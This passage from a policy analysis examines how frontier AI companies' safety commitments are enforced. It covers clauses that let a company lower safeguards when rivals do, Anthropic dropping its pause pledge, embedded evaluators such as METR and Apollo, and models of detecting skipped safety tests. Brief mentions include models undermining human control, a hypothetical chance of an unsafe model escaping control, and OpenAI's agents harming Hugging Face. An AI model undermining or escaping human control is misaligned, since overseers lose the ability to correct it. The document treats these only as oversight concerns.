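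Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching its own records. Punishing such a disclosure heavily could discourage other companies from searching theirs. Suppose outsiders would discover an incident one time in five and then impose a penalty of 10. A company that conceals the incident faces an expected penalty of 2, so it gains by reporting only if the penalty for a reported incident is below 2. A harsher penalty for concealment would make reporting more attractive without increasing the penalty for voluntary reports.

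### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

Some companies have written a form of reciprocity into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of thirteen frameworks take competitors' models into account. Broadly, a developer may lower its safeguards if a rival has a model with similar abilities and weaker protection.

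Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would also make the case for regulation to the US government. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set stricter conditions for doing the same. OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

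The other four companies were less explicit. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole field adopts them. Meta counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not occur without it, so a similar model from a rival could make Meta's count as less dangerous.

Anthropic's reason was that its own contribution to the risk would be small once another dangerous model existed. OpenAI argued that its own safeguards can achieve less when a rival is careless. Williams and colleagues suggest that safeguards take time and money and may put a careful company at a disadvantage, a further reason that does not appear in any of the frameworks.

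These clauses could deter a rival slightly, because a company that cuts its safeguards to move faster gains less if its competitors do the same. But the clauses are poorly designed for punishment. A rival can trigger them without breaking any promise, and it would keep part of its advantage because OpenAI has undertaken to remain more protective. The public would bear much of the harm from weaker safeguards. The clauses mainly limit what a developer loses by being more careful than others.

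These clauses also do little about hidden breaches. OpenAI would need rigorous confirmation before responding, and Google DeepMind's clause refers to publicly available models with weaker security. If a rival secretly skipped a test before letting its staff use a new model, nobody else would know there was anything to respond to. Anthropic's clause could apply before a rival had passed a threshold, which left more room to act on suspicion but also more room for error.

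Williams and colleagues think companies are likely to misjudge their rivals' models and safeguards. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before it had established whether the model needed them. A rival's safeguards may be confidential, or may operate before a model's release and leave no trace that outsiders can see. A company that overestimates what a rival's model can do, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, will think it has grounds to lower its own safeguards.

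Repeated errors in judging a rival's safeguards could add up even if each company tries to be more careful than the other. Suppose two developers take turns adjusting their safeguards. Each aims to be 5 percent more protective than its rival appears to be, but overlooks a tenth of the rival's safeguards because they are confidential. Each adjustment then sets a developer's safeguards at 94.5 percent of its rival's true level. After ten adjustments, safeguards have fallen to 57 percent of their starting level.

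Even with perfect information, a second unsafe model can add to the danger. A terrorist may not know about the first model or be able to run it, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together. Accidents also tend to rise as more people use poorly protected models. If each unsafe model had an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second would almost double the chance that at least one escapes. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers, though they accept that matching a rival can sound reasonable.

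### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

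Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause was not retaliation either. Anthropic did not accuse a rival of breaking a promise, and the withdrawal did its rivals little harm. If anything, Anthropic withdrew the pledge because of competitors that had never promised to pause. An offer to pause whenever named rivals also paused would have been closer to reciprocity, but Anthropic would have needed a way to check that they had paused.

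Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for removing the pledge. He said it put enormous pressure on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting otherwise could force a very costly pause. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but outsiders would have found it hard to tell because most of the evidence was inside the company. Removing the pledge may therefore have made it easier for Anthropic to assess its models honestly, much as an escape clause in a trade agreement gives a government less reason to hide protectionist measures.

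Critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, however, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher, another critic, argues that Anthropic's policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. She also points to a separate, much thinner framework that Anthropic published shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. That law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote the thinner framework to comply, and left its more detailed promises in a document with no legal force. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since parties tend to promise less when somebody can hold them to it.

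Anthropic slowed down later in the year, though no pledge required it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out new voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that a six-week delay was substantial when leading American companies were often only a few months apart.

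Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but not whether it has started training one. The company had sold shares to the public for the first time eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion, so investors might now sue over a false statement about the delay. This gives Anthropic a new reason to be truthful, but only if someone outside the company could discover the lie.

### Evaluators inside the companies

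In September Amodei had proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could notice skipped tests and neglected security while there was still time to respond.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which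 METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine human control, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
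- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with evidence of a breach might therefore stay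 silent. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. He also described a useful procedure in the terms. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, though a refusal would be weak evidence of a breach if OpenAI also refused for ordinary commercial reasons.

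METR's earlier work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what such access can reveal. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and listed a higher figure as plausible. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff over about eleven weeks. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration.

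Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for faster research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report could not easily have reached that conclusion. Such readers could sometimes spot weak reasoning, but METR (2026) had also needed more than the company's assurances in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

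The public still could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. He may be right, but the redacted evidence is a private signal, and anyone who wants to act on it has to trust METR. METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, which makes it easier to trust.

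The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has added little enforcement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors. By December at least two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had brought in outsiders, and both linked this to the Accord. But the Accord is voluntary, and the companies largely decide whom to admit and what to show them. Anthropic chose Accenture as one of its evaluators, although the two already ran a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

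### What better detection would change

The trigger-strategy model illustrates why access matters. Suppose a company gains 0.5, on the same scale as before, by secretly skipping a safety test, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Outsiders with nobody inside the company detect the breach 8 percent of the time, while evaluators with good access detect it 60 percent of the time. Both detection rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

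| Detection rate | Largest gain deterred by two periods of punishment | Largest gain deterred by permanent punishment | The same, if punishment costs the violator a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.87 | 3.41 | 0.34 |

Two periods of punishment are enough to deter a gain of 0.5 at the higher detection rate, but even permanent punishment cannot deter it at the lower rate. If rivals retaliate only by skipping their own tests, the punishment may do the violator little harm. The last column shows that such weak punishment fails to deter the breach even with good detection, however long it lasts.

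Temporary access is much less useful if a company can choose when to cheat. Suppose evaluators are present for four months of each one-year period. If breaches occur at random times, the average detection rate is about 25 percent, and four periods of punishment deter them. If the company waits until the evaluators leave, the rate falls back to 8 percent. Evaluators could prevent this by staying permanently or returning at times the company cannot predict.

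Evaluators may also raise false alarms. METR found that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. If the false alarm rate rose from 0.05 to 0.2, two periods of punishment would still be barely enough to deter a breach, but the value of the arrangement to each party would fall from 9.2 to 7.5. When an evaluator suspects a breach, further questions should therefore come before any penalty.

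### Who could punish a developer?

Rivals would need a penalty that hurts the violator without making their own models more dangerous. They could stop sharing safety research, or a supplier could withhold chips or computing services. A company can usually delay a model or stop dealing with another firm on its own, but competition law limits what companies can do together. An agreement among competitors to slow down could look like a cartel's limit on output, and a joint refusal to supply a violator could look like an illegal boycott.

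A safety purpose does not necessarily excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to prevent unsafe construction. European law has sometimes been more lenient, and in 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop making their least energy-efficient models. AI developers could reduce the legal risk by having an independent evaluator publish its findings and each deciding separately how to respond, but they might need a government's permission for closer coordination.

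Customers can take their business elsewhere without breaking competition law. They have good reason to do so if a breach exposes their data or makes a product unreliable, but less if the danger falls on others. A developer that skips a test may even give them a better model sooner. Hugging Face, for example, did not have to be an OpenAI customer to be harmed by OpenAI's agents. Large buyers could still write contracts that require access to evaluators' findings.

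Staff often know more about a company's conduct than any customer or rival. They can refuse to take part in a breach, report it or resign, and a company may struggle to replace senior researchers. But they have a lot to lose. OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about speaking to outsiders.

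Governments can impose larger penalties and apply them to every company in their territory. So far the penalties for breaking a safety framework have been small. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. Anthropic was reportedly approaching that revenue early in 2026. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could cost the company more, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies.

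National laws also do not reach foreign rivals. China has binding rules for AI services offered to the public, and its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. But the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that these rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a developer. An American company that slowed down could not easily check whether a Chinese competitor was doing the same.

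Amodei now wants a law that would require embedded evaluators and let regulators block a release or even internal training. Suppose a new model would bring in a quarter of a company's $20 billion annual revenue, and a regulator could delay it by six weeks after an alarm. The delay would cost the company about $577 million in revenue. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 8 percent, cheating would raise the company's expected penalty by only about $17 million. If evaluators detected 60 percent of breaches, cheating would raise the expected penalty by about $317 million.
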